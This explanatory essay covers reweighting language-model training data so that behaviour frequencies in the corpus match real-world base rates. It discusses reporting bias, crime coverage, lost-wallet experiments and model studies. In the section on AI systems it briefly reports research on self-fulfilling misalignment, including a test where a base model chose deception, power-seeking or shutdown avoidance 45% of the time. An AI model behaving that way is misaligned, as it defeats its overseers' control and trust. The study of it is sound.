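# Reweighting training data to match how often good and bad behaviour occurs in the world

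## What does it mean for a training corpus to get a base rate wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It acquires its abilities from a corpus, a body of existing text that often runs to trillions of words and word-pieces. A base rate is how often something occurs in a stated population, per stated unit (per person, per encounter, per day). A corpus can give a badly distorted picture of base rates even if every sentence in it is true, because people write a good deal about murders and rescues and very little about ordinary days when nobody harms or rescues anyone.

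The proposed remedy is to give each training example an importance weight equal to the behaviour's frequency in the world divided by its frequency in the corpus. Over-reported behaviour then counts for less during training, and under-reported behaviour counts for more. A frequency-based scheme weights each document by the behaviour it shows, while a source-based scheme gives the same weight to every document from a source or genre, such as news or fiction.

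Developers routinely filter and weight their data by token, by sample and by group of sources, as *MALBO* (2025), a work on teams of language models, notes in its background chapter. They do this to get a better mixture. The proposal is unusual because it weights data to match how often good and bad behaviour occurs in the world.

### Learning by predicting the next token

A token is a word or a piece of a word. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token the author actually wrote slightly more probable, and repeats this across the corpus. As *MALBO* explains, this next-token prediction is maximum likelihood estimation, a search for the parameters that make the observed text most probable.

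A small invented case shows why frequency matters to such a procedure. Suppose that *n* passages open with the words "The clerk looked at the lost wallet and", that in *k* of them the clerk goes on to contact the owner, and that in the other *n* − *k* the clerk keeps it. If the model gives probability *p* to the clerk contacting the owner, its total loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) over these passages is

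−*k* log *p* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = *k*/*n*. With 70 honest clerks in 100 passages the best prediction is 0.7, whatever clerks do in life. If a developer counts some passages twice, or at half weight, the best prediction moves with them, and the whole proposal depends on this.

In real training, a model seldom meets the same opening many times, so it has to generalise from similar passages. Its predictions also depend on all the preceding text, so it may give one probability to an honest clerk in a crime novel and another in a police report. It therefore learns a set of frequencies for each behaviour, each tied to a kind of context. How closely trained models match the frequencies in their text is an empirical question, and the match is not exact. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models partly make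 up for what writers leave unsaid but overestimate how likely very rare things are.

Training also has stages. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built a set of fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, and give the quantities:

- **Pretraining**, the long first stage of learning from general text, took 500 billion tokens of web text.
- **Midtraining**, a shorter stage on selected text, took another 50 billion, nearly all of it long or higher-quality documents, with a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. The product at this point is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has little sense of what an instruction is.
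- **Post-training** shapes the assistant's conduct. Here the models learned to imitate 2.15 million example conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and then learned from 270,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was preferable to the other.

Pretraining thus accounts for roughly nine tenths of the tokens. Most of the text that people wrote for their own purposes also enters at this stage, so a mismatch with the world is most likely to arise here. A developer could apply weights at any stage.

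### One lost wallet, three frequencies

"Frequency" can refer to how often a behaviour occurs in the world, in the corpus or in the trained model, and arguments about reweighting go wrong when they switch between these meanings. Returning a lost wallet is a useful example for all three because researchers have measured how often people do it.

The *world frequency* of a behaviour is its base rate in reality, as far as anyone can measure it. For returning lost wallets, the largest measurement comes from *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019). Research assistants handed 17,303 wallets to employees at banks, museums, post offices, hotels and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries, each time saying they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry. Each wallet was transparent and held a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's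 email address. It counted as returned if somebody emailed the owner within 100 days. Employees returned 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the team also tried $94.15, the rate was 46% with no money, 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

So even this well-measured act has no single world frequency. The figure depends on what the wallet contains, and country averages run from 14% to 76%. It also depends on the unit, here one wallet handed to an employee behind a counter. *Caring and sharing* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of that year's World Happiness Report, gives return rates of over 80% for wallets that experimenters dropped in the open in Toronto and two thirds for 200 wallets dropped in 20 North American cities. The email is only a proxy for honesty,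 and *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* argues in its title for interpreting it in light of local customs.

Common beliefs about how often people behave well can't replace measurement, because they can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Toronto residents expected 23% of lost wallets to come back, and Helliwell and colleagues conclude that people are too pessimistic about each other. But when Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American results, respondents guessed that 73% of empty wallets and 55% of the fullest ones would be returned. They expected returns to fall as the amount of money increased, when in fact returns rose. Their guess for empty wallets was also well above the 46% returned across the three countries together.

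The *corpus frequency* is the share of the relevant training text that shows the behaviour. For lost wallets, it is the share of passages about somebody finding one in which the owner gets it back. No published count for wallets appears to exist, and it is hard to guess even whether the corpus frequency is too high or too low. Local newspapers often report on the taxi driver who hands in a bag of cash, while crime fiction more often features somebody who pockets the wallet. When a hotel receptionist emails the owner, the only text produced is that two-line email. A count might come out at 70% or at 20%, and it would match the real-world rate of 40% only by luck.

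The *model frequency* is the rate at which a trained model predicts, reports or performs the behaviour in a stated test. The definition includes the test because the same model can give quite different results in different tests. An experimenter could ask the model what percentage of wallets people return, have it finish the story of the clerk a thousand times and count the endings, or put it in charge of a hotel's lost-property inbox and watch whether it writes to the owner. A model that correctly put the human rate at 40% and itself wrote to the owner every time would not be contradicting itself.

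Researchers have run both kinds of test with economic games instead of wallets. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) tested prediction with a trust game, in which one player passes money to another, who decides how much to send back. Twenty models had to predict the fraction returned, for which the human mean is 0.372. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested performance by having models play the games themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate, human studies report cooperation rates between 0.20 and 0.50. Every model fell outside that range, either cooperating far more than people or not cooperating at all. The corpus may not be the cause, since post-training also shapes how an assistant plays.

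A corpus gets a base rate wrong when a behaviour's frequency in the corpus differs from its frequency in the world, measured in the same population and per the same unit. This definition leaves open whether the error carries over to the model and which kind of test would show it.

### Why writers leave out the ordinary

In their 2013 conference paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme named the discrepancy between reality and its description in text "reporting bias". Their best-known example is that "murdered" appears nearly four times as often as "breathed" in about a trillion words of web text.

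They trace the bias in part to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity (1975), under which speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. Rudinger (2017), in the seminar slides *Bias in Text*, illustrates it with someone who has to say what she is doing. "Reading a paper for class" is a helpful reply, while "Breathing, and occasionally blinking" is true but useless. Speakers leave out what the hearer can assume, which is mostly what usually happens, so the more regular a behaviour is, the more often it goes unmentioned. In a town where everyone assumes that clerks return wallets, people have little reason to mention a returned wallet. Because the amount left out depends on how regular the behaviour is, no single correction factor could work for all behaviours.

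People write about what is unexpected, but Gordon and Van Durme point out that they also write about what interests them and what they value. A report on a forest fire gives the number of people killed but does not mention the chipmunks, and people do not record a scratch on someone's left arm, although having one is unusual. Serious wrongdoing is both unexpected and important to readers, so people over-report it. They over-report heroic kindness for the same reasons, and under-report ordinary decency. Gordon and Van Durme add that the bias varies with genre, because a sports page and a financial newspaper over-report different things. Source-based schemes build on this observation.

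Collecting more text does not help, because the additional writers have the same habits. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) make this argument for image captions, where people rarely count objects or say what is absent from a picture. They found these gaps both in a web collection of about two billion captions and in captions written by language models. This suggests that synthetic documents, which are texts a model writes for use in training, do not automatically fix the problem.

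Text does contain some evidence of what is ordinary, though. "I hadn't slept in days" reports an exception, which implies that people normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme recommend mining such sentences, and a language model might learn from them what a simple count of events would miss. But these sentences reflect what the writer expected. A story in which the owner is astonished to get her wallet back implies that wallets are seldom returned, and the Toronto figures show that this common expectation can be far off.

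### Mentioning, depicting, condemning and recommending

To work out a corpus frequency, somebody has to decide which texts show the behaviour, and matching words is a poor way to do it. When Kamath and colleagues searched that web collection for words to do with counting, they got hits in 8.8% of the captions. They then checked a sample by hand and estimated that only 1.7% of captions involved any actual counting of things in the picture. (A search for "right of", meant to find spatial relations, also finds "right of way".)

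With conduct, there are more distinctions to make. One example is a clerk who keeps the wallet. A statute on lost property *mentions* the act. A short story in which the clerk pockets the cash *depicts* it. A newspaper column that calls him a thief *condemns* it, and a forum post that advises finders to keep the cash *recommends* it. One text can do several of these things, as when a novel depicts an act in order to condemn it, which is common.

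Only a depiction of an act resembles an instance that could be compared with a count of instances in the world. In fiction, even that instance is invented. Condemnations and recommendations are evidence of what writers think about the act, which may have little to do with how often people commit it. Some mentions can't usefully be counted as instances. For example, a news item about the wallet experiment is one document that summarises 17,303 cases.

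Confusing these categories could lead a reweighting scheme to give less weight to the wrong documents. Gordon and Van Durme describe Knext, a program that extracted general claims from text, including 126 instances of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Such a claim can come from a fantastical text, or from a sentence that denies it. A language model is at least trained on the denial along with the claim. But a classifier that sorts documents by the behaviour in them could mistake an objection to theft for an example of it, and a developer who used that classifier to reduce the weight of theft would also reduce the weight of the objections.

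### People and AI systems

The question about base rates applies to the behaviour of both people and AI systems. People wrote about how artificial minds would behave long before any existed, and the corpus now includes science fiction as well as technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Most of those papers are warnings, but they still contain many pages of AI systems deceiving people. Tice and colleagues used lists of blocked terms to find general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, and flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. In the terms above, that figure measures mention, so the share that depicts an AI system misbehaving must be smaller.

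A world frequency for AI systems needs a population and a unit, as the wallets did: which systems, in which year, per conversation or per task. It also goes out of date faster, since each new release changes the population. Test scores do not supply a world frequency. Tice and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. Each question offers an AI system two courses of action, one of them misaligned, meaning that it involves things like deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On the questions based on articles about AI safety, their base model trained on ordinary, unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. That is a model frequency from a test made up entirely of tempting situations, not the rate at which AI systems misbehave outside the test.

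The two populations also differ in whether reweighting can affect their behaviour. Hotel clerks return wallets at the same rate however a developer weights a corpus, but a model trained on text about AI systems is itself an AI system and may learn to behave as the text describes. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given persona. They use "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the case in which stories of misbehaving AI make the resulting model behave worse. If they are right, a developer who reweights text about AI to match how existing systems behave will change how the next one behaves, and so change the frequency that the weights were supposed to match.

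## How far does the frequency of behaviour in text depart from its frequency in the world?

Researchers have compared official statistics with counts of text for a few kinds of event, mainly crimes, crashes and deaths. The gaps range from less than a factor of ten to a factor of many thousands. Their size depends on the kind of text, the place, and whether the researcher counts events or people.

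### Verbs, crashes and races

Gordon and Van Durme took their counts from a table of word sequences that Google compiled from web pages in about 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times in the table and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Murdered" is also more common than "breathed", and "was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time".

These comparisons are better evidence that a bias exists than of how large it is, since nobody has counted how often people hug. "Murdered" is also used as an adjective, as in "the murdered man", which "breathed" hardly ever is. The result also depends on the tool. Gordon and Van Durme also looked at claims that the extraction program Knext had drawn from a different collection of books, news and blogs. In that set, the claim that a person may breathe appeared 41,215 times and the claim that a person may murder someone appeared 16,890 times, which reverses the order.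 This is partly because Knext discards a murder if the sentence doesn't mention a victim.

Mentions of crashes can be compared with real counts. In 2006 the United States had about 4.3 million car crashes, 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentions car crashes 1.7 million times, motorcycle crashes 269,000 times and plane crashes 604,000 times. That is 0.4 mentions for each car crash, 2.7 for each motorcycle crash and about 7,300 for each plane crash, so there are about 18,000 times as many mentions per plane crash as per car crash. The ratio is rough because the crash counts cover one country in one year, while the web text is not limited to that country or year.

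The bias also favours some good outcomes. "Won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Gordon and Van Durme inferred that the distortion is pervasive, but they did not try to estimate its overall size. Doing so would require real-world frequencies for far more kinds of event than anyone has data on.

### News

News over-represents violent and sudden events. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared the number of deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the number of articles that mentioned each cause in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was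 over 18,000 times. Coverage was similar across the three outlets, despite their different politics.

These figures are too rough to use as importance weights, which would be 1/43 for a homicide article and about 10 for a heart-disease article. As Acisu (2025) explains in the methods document of the same title, the search terms for homicide included "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime", so the count of homicide articles includes many about violence that killed nobody. The terrorism articles include coverage of foreign conflicts, but the death count includes only the 16 deaths that occurred in the United States. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact ratios, since a search of more than 200 American news sources gave similar shares.

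News coverage was also out of proportion to deaths over a longer period. Calvin Isch analysed 823,406 articles published by major American outlets between 1999 and 2020. He found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Terrorism therefore got more than 11,000 times as much coverage per death. Articles on sensational risks were also more negative in tone, while those on chronic disease were fairly neutral.

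Deaths from heart disease are not behaviour, of course, so crime is the closer comparison. Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, coded a month of local crime stories in six American newspapers and set them beside the FBI's figures for the same areas. Added together, the six papers give these totals:

| Crime | Stories | Crimes in the FBI figures | Stories per 100 crimes |
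|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 64 | 46 | 139 |
| Rape | 12 | 210 | 5.7 |
| Robbery | 27 | 891 | 3.0 |
| Aggravated assault | 33 | 1,863 | 1.8 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 10 | 1,515 | 0.7 |
| Larceny-theft | 32 | 5,060 | 0.6 |
| Burglary | 12 | 2,612 | 0.5 |

A murder generated about 220 times as many stories as a theft. The FBI figures are monthly averages, those for one city were three years old, and a single murder can produce several stories as the case goes through the courts, but these factors are far too small to explain a 220-fold difference. The true gap for minor offences is probably wider, because victims do not report every crime to the police.

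The totals hide a large difference between places. Detroit and El Paso had similar populations, about 700,000 and 670,000. In an average month, Detroit had 26 murders and its paper ran 23 murder stories, while El Paso had one murder and its paper ran 14. Detroit therefore had 26 times as many murders as El Paso but less than twice as many murder stories. Dailey and Wenger suggest that crime stops being news where it is commonplace. If so, the correct weight for a murder story depends on how common murder is where the story was written, and applying one weight to all murder stories would leave the ratio of stories between the two cities unchanged.

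Other studies also found large differences between outlets and places. *Violent Crime And Media Coverage In One City* (O'Hear, 2020) collected a year of crime stories from a daily newspaper and an internet news site that covered the same mid-sized city. Homicides made up 61% of the coverage in one and 27% in the other. *News media coverage and the epidemiology of homicide* (Sorenson, Manz and Berk, 1998) compared 9,442 homicides in Los Angeles County over five years with 2,782 stories about homicide in the *Los Angeles Times*. So a crime can average less than one story for every three cases and still be heavily over-reported relative to other crimes, here assaults and thefts, which got even less coverage.

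No such table can be compiled for ordinary good conduct, because no agency records kind acts. Field experiments on honesty and helping are the closest substitute.

News can also distort what other people write. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although, as Our World in Data points out, crime fell a lot over the period. People who believe that crime is rising presumably also write that it is. A training corpus then contains these false general statements about crime as well as the excess of crime stories from the news.

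### Fiction

The comparison is different for fiction, because novelists invent events instead of selecting them. A detective novel must have a crime, usually a murder. Detroit, which had the highest crime rate of any large American city in Dailey and Wenger's sources, had about one murder a month for every 27,000 residents. A novel with thirty named characters and one murder in a month would have a murder rate 900 times as high.

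That calculation applies to one genre, which readers choose for its murders. A romance or a school story may contain none. But fictional crime is in high demand, and Our World in Data notes that some of the most successful television series are crime dramas. Fiction as a whole very likely contains far more killing per character than life does, and more heroic rescue as well.

Fiction may still record small decencies better than news does. Novelists have people thank waiters and make tea for visitors, which no newspaper would report. Gordon and Van Durme's tables do not separate fiction from other genres. A useful count would have to measure each behaviour separately, because murder could be 900 times too frequent in a novel where people thank each other about as often as in life.

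### Social media and the prolific few

On social media, the mismatch between text and behaviour comes mainly from who does the writing. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guesses in their three studies were about 40%, while an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues had measured 3.1%. For Facebook, participants guessed that 47% of users had shared false news, against a measured 8.5%. They guessed that 36.5% had shared ten or more false articles, when under 0.5% had.

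In the second study, all but eight of the 185 participants overestimated how many accounts post toxic comments. They had not misunderstood what counted as toxic, because they did well at sorting sample comments into toxic and non-toxic.

The 3.1% depends on a strict definition. Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as severely toxic only if software estimated that at least nine in ten readers would find it so. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to five in ten, the share of accounts rose to 33.1%, not far below what people had guessed. Their finding that harmful users are a tiny minority therefore applies only to the worst comments, and milder rudeness is fairly widespread.

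The most important number for a training corpus is the share of content that toxic accounts write. On Reddit, the 3.1% of accounts that had posted something severely toxic wrote 33.3% of all content, counting everything they posted, toxic or not. Participants in the first study guessed this share quite well, at 38%, but attributed it to far too many people.

The arithmetic behind this applies to any text that people contribute voluntarily. If a group makes up a share *q* of the writers and produces a share *s* of the text, its members write on average

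[*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

times as much as everyone else. With *q* = 0.031 and *s* = 0.333 the answer is about 16. A developer who collects comments is sampling people in proportion to how much they write, so an account with 5,000 comments enters the corpus 500 times as often as one with ten. Pick an account at random and the chance that it has posted something severely toxic is 3%. Pick a comment at random and the chance that its author has done so is one in three.

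Part of the link between toxicity and volume arises simply because people who comment more have more chances to write something toxic. Suppose everyone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing something severely toxic in any given comment. Someone who writes ten comments then has a 1% chance of writing at least one toxic comment, and someone who writes 500 has a 39% chance. Prolific accounts would look worse even if they were no more toxic per comment. It is unclear from the account totals how much of the Reddit pattern comes from this effect. The distinction matters for reweighting because per-person and per-comment frequencies call for different corrections.

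A developer could make the corpus representative of people who post by dividing the weight of each comment by the number of comments its author wrote, but this requires knowing which texts share an author. No weighting can represent people who read but never post, because they wrote none of the text. A model trained on the comments, mostly without names attached, is exposed to the same volume of hostility that Lee and colleagues' participants had noticed, and could plausibly reproduce their error about how many people are hostile.

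### Why text can be mostly positive and still over-report the bad

A well-known finding seems to conflict with the idea that text is full of murder and toxicity. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (PNAS, 2015), Dodds and colleagues had native speakers of ten languages rate how happy common words made them feel. In every language, positive words outnumbered negative ones.

It isn't a contradiction, partly because the ratings apply to single words, not events. A report of a killing may say that the victim loved her family and that friends gathered to celebrate her life. Most of the emotional words in that sentence are positive, so a developer who scored documents by their vocabulary could easily classify the report as good news.

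Even if the ratings did apply to events, text could be mostly positive and still overstate bad behaviour. Suppose a town has 2,000 kind acts and two cruel ones in a week, and people write about one in every hundred kind acts and one in every two cruel acts. The week's text then describes 20 kind acts and one cruel act, so 95% of the acts in it are kind. But cruelty makes up 4.8% of the acts in the text and 0.1% of the acts in the town, so the text overstates its share by a factor of nearly 48. Dodds and colleagues' result bears on whether good outnumbers bad in a corpus, not on whether their ratio in the corpus matches their ratio in the world.

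The news studies show that violent crime takes up too much of the news relative to other crimes and causes of death. This doesn't mean that a web corpus as a whole contains more cruelty than kindness, and it very likely doesn't.

### Scholarly text

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that social psychology is slanted, as newspapers are. The field's best-known stories are about obedience, cruelty, conformity and bias, and the article attributes this selection to incentives in publishing, the media and teaching. If the article is right, a developer can't simply use research on human behaviour to correct for the slant in newspapers.

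*Manufacturing Pessimism* describes two mechanisms. The first is competition for attention, which favours dramatic and morally arousing results, as it does in newsrooms. The second is institutional: psychologists gain authority when human conduct looks like a problem that needs expert correction, so findings that ordinary people are biased or morally weak help to justify the field and its remedies. As evidence, the article cites archival work showing that researchers staged classic studies and framed them selectively to yield a pessimistic moral. It also cites the replication crisis, in which many published results failed when other researchers repeated the experiments.

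This argument concerns which stories became dominant, and it gives no ratio like those for homicide. The market mechanism also does not always favour bad news, because surprising results can attract readers whether they are hopeful or gloomy. The finding that wallets containing more money were returned more often was a hopeful surprise. The institutional mechanism is harder to offset, because it would operate even if readers tired of gloomy findings.

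A famous obedience experiment is a poor source of base rates for reweighting, even when its data are sound. The experimenter designs a situation to produce obedience, so the result is the rate at which people obey once placed in that situation. The experiment does not measure how often people meet such situations outside the laboratory, and textbooks that repeat the obedience rate for decades seldom have any data on this.

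### Text about AI systems

It is much less certain whether text about AI systems overstates or understates how often they behave badly, because two of the biases described above have opposite effects. Novelists and reporters have reason to write about machines that deceive or rebel, but little reason to write about an assistant that correctly reformats a spreadsheet. Companies, however, publish a great deal of text in which their products work perfectly. The balance between these biases could differ from one corpus to another.

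Tice and colleagues flagged 9.30% of pretraining data, but that figure measures only how much of the data mentions AI, so it can't show how far the behaviour described in text departs from behaviour in the world. A good measure would separate favourable from unfavourable depictions and real systems from invented ones. It would also have to be based on the behaviour an article describes rather than the article's tone, because a cheerful product review may describe an assistant that made up a source.

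## Do language models take over the frequencies of the text they learn from?

In the lost-wallet example, the best prediction equals the frequency in the text. A model that always worked this way would reproduce every gap between text and world, including the 18,000-fold one between plane crashes and car crashes. Real models can also use other information in the corpus, which contains crime statistics as well as thrillers, and physiology textbooks that give the breathing rate. Small models from around 2020 still reproduced much of the skew in text. Far larger ones recover some facts that writers seldom state, though the models tested so far know population statistics poorly. A model's own behaviour is a less reliable guide to its corpus, because most of the models whose behaviour researchers have tested had already gone through post-training.

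### Breathing and murder in three early models

Shwartz and Choi made the most direct comparison in 2020, using three models that are now outdated. BERT and RoBERTa fill in a missing word in a sentence, and GPT-2 continues a text. The comparison covered 20 things that people do or that happen to them, from thinking to being abandoned at birth.

For the world frequencies, Shwartz and Choi estimated how often each thing happens in an average American lifetime of 78.54 years. At 23,040 breaths a day, a person takes about 660 million breaths. One death in 229 is a murder, which gives 0.0044 murders per lifetime. For the corpus frequencies, they counted how often each verb follows "person is" in the same Google table of word sequences that Gordon and Van Durme had used. For the model frequencies, they gave each model sentences such as "The person is ___" and took the highest score it assigned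 to the verb in any of them. They then converted each set of numbers into shares:

| Action | World | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.526 | 0.0921 | 0.174 | 0.00866 |
| Breathing | 0.242 | 0.00351 | 0.0204 | 0.00811 |
| Being arrested | 1.16 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0506 | 0.00523 | 0.0985 |
| Being murdered | 1.60 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0299 | 0.0515 | 0.0788 |

To sum up the mismatch, Shwartz and Choi used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P*(*a*) is an action's share in the world and *Q*(*a*) its share in the text or the model, the divergence is the sum over all actions of

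*P*(*a*) log [*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)],

which is zero when the two sets of shares agree. The web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77 each. The models were therefore further from the world than the text was, and Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify the bias in their training corpus.

The numbers are stronger evidence that models inherit the bias than that they amplify it. The divergence formula multiplies each term by the action's share in the world, and thinking, breathing and blinking make up nearly nine tenths of that total. The divergence therefore mostly measures how far a model underrates these common actions, and murder hardly affects it. BERT's result is also odd. Its printed shares for all three actions are closer to the real-world shares than the text's are, so its divergence ought to be lower than the text's.

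A simpler check compares murder with breathing directly. In the web text, being murdered has 8.5 times the share of breathing. The ratio is 2.5 for BERT, 4.6 for GPT-2 and 9.7 for RoBERTa, so BERT and GPT-2 narrowed the gap a little and RoBERTa widened it. In the world, a breath is about 150 billion times as common as a murder, so all three models had the order wrong, and the differences between them are trivial compared with that error.

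Some of the world figures are unreliable. The figure of 50,000 thoughts a day comes from a website called Subliminal Pro, and the arrest figure is a yearly rate used in place of a lifetime one. Errors of this size hardly matter next to gaps of many billions. A more serious weakness is that Google's table is only a substitute for the text the models learned from. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people, and RoBERTa's included a great deal of web text. Shwartz and Choi suggest that this explains why BERT overestimated the frequency of dying and RoBERTa that of being murdered or arrested.

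The other weakness is that a model's score reflects how well a word fits a sentence. Shwartz and Choi warn that it is not an estimate of how often something happens. People write "the person is breathing" mainly when it was in doubt, for example after an accident. Even a model with perfect information about how often people breathe would be right to give "breathing" a low score in that sentence, because its task is to predict what people write. The experiment shows that models learn writers' habits, but leaves open whether they learn anything else about the world.

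The same habits affect the stories that models generate. When the prompt described a man turning on a faucet, one version of GPT-2 wrote that his blood "was sprayed everywhere". With a different method of choosing words, the same model wrote that water gushed out of the sink. When the prompt described a man getting a parking ticket, he was arrested in several of the continuations.

Shwartz and Choi also tested Gordon and Van Durme's suggestion of learning what is normal from sentences that report an exception. They used questions about cause and effect, such as whether a girl who finds a bug in her cereal loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. Each model scored sentences of the form "so she lost her appetite". Scoring sentences of the form "yet, somehow, she did not lose her appetite" as well usually made the answers slightly worse, and the best model's accuracy fell from 61% to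 60%. The word "not" had too little effect on the models' scores. This is evidence against using such sentences to question a small model, but not against training on them.

Later and larger models did not fully close the gap. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models, from BERT to the much newer MPT, on pairs of sentences that differ only slightly. The models almost always preferred "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, at preferring "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny". Laptops never buy people, so every kind of text points to the same answer for the first pair. Boys do occasionally tutor adults, so the second pair requires a sense of how often that happens. Base rates of good and bad behaviour require the same sense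 of frequency, since someone who finds a wallet can return it or keep it.

### Yellow bananas and larger models

Colours are a convenient test of whether a model's predictions match the text or the world, because people agree about the colours of objects and writers leave out the obvious ones. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with word counts from books and with the predictions of 14 text-only models.

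The models' average correlation with the word counts from the books was about 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement), higher than their average correlation with the human ratings, which was between 0.40 and 0.43. They did worst on objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, as expected from reporting bias. On those objects, the models were on average about 5% further from human judgement than the word counts were, but there was practically no difference on objects that can be any colour, such as cars and shirts.

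All of these models were small. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on much larger ones, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters. For objects with one typical colour, picking the most common colour in the books gave the right answer 44% of the time. The largest GPT-3 reached 82% and the largest PaLM 81%. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and judged only one a clear mistake, the answer that picnic baskets are red. They attributed the rest to ambiguous questions or to the way the dataset was built.

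Performance depended heavily on how they asked. In one version the model saw only the words "It is known that most bananas have the color", and in another it first saw five solved examples. The correlations for the three sizes of PaLM, over all objects, were:

| Model size | People, no examples | Books, no examples | People, five examples | Books, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
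| 62 billion | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 540 billion | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Without examples, even the largest model was closer to the books than to people, but five examples were enough to reverse this. The largest GPT-3 showed the same reversal. Five examples are far too few to teach a model the colours of 521 objects, so it must have learned most of them in training, and the examples only made it use that knowledge. If behaviour works in the same way, a large model could know roughly how often people are honest and still write stories in which people behave as they do in fiction.

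The improvement may have a less impressive explanation, because the word counts include only phrases in which the colour comes just before the object. A sentence in a children's book such as "Bananas turn yellow when they are ripe" adds nothing to the count for "yellow banana", but a large model may well have learned from it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the books used for the counts are not the models' actual training text. Their result shows that large models do not simply repeat the pairings of neighbouring words. It can't show that they correct for a bias in the text as a whole, because that text may make it clear enough that bananas are yellow.

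Colour is also an easier problem than behaviour. A model needs only the most common answer to get a carrot's colour right, whereas the arrest rate requires a number. A model may correctly predict that most people are not arrested this year but be unable to estimate whether the share who are is 0.3% or 10%.

### Asking models for American statistics

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested language models' knowledge of such numbers in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. They made 169 tasks from ten large American datasets on topics including drug use, health, schooling, spending and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model has to say how something varies with one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 combine two to five characteristics.

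The experimenters ask the questions in two formats. In the question-and-answer format, they give the model a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" with the options yes and no, and look at the probability it gives each option. If it gives 0.01 to yes and 0.03 to no, they count that as a 25% rate. They average over different orders of the answers to cancel out any preference for the first option. In the other format, they ask for the probability directly, and the model picks a band such as 0–5%.

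A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data. A score of 0 means they are no better than an ignorant guess. That guess is an equal probability for every answer or, in the harder tasks, "nobody" or "everybody", whichever is closer to the truth. For example, if 20% of a group have done something and the model says 30%, its error is half that of guessing "nobody", so it scores about 50.

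The best averages were low:

| Format | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

On 63 of the harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher than the open models but still did poorly. A baseline that gave every group the national average, ignoring differences between groups, scored 46. Plečko and colleagues note that if this baseline were the zero point, every model they tested would score close to 0. Both OpenAI models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since, so current models may do better.

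Asking the model for a rate gave a better answer than asking about one person and reading off the probabilities, even though both questions concerned the same people and the same behaviour. A developer checking whether reweighting had worked could therefore get an encouraging or a discouraging result from the same model, depending on the format of the question.

Models did best on the FBI's arrest figures, the census data, and the figures on who earns which degrees and who holds which jobs. Government agencies publish the exact tables online for all of these except the census data. This suggests that a model can learn a base rate by reading a sentence or table that states it, without counting instances. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the answers and found none, though their check was indirect. They also let GPT-4.1 search the web for each question in 11 tasks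 on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again.

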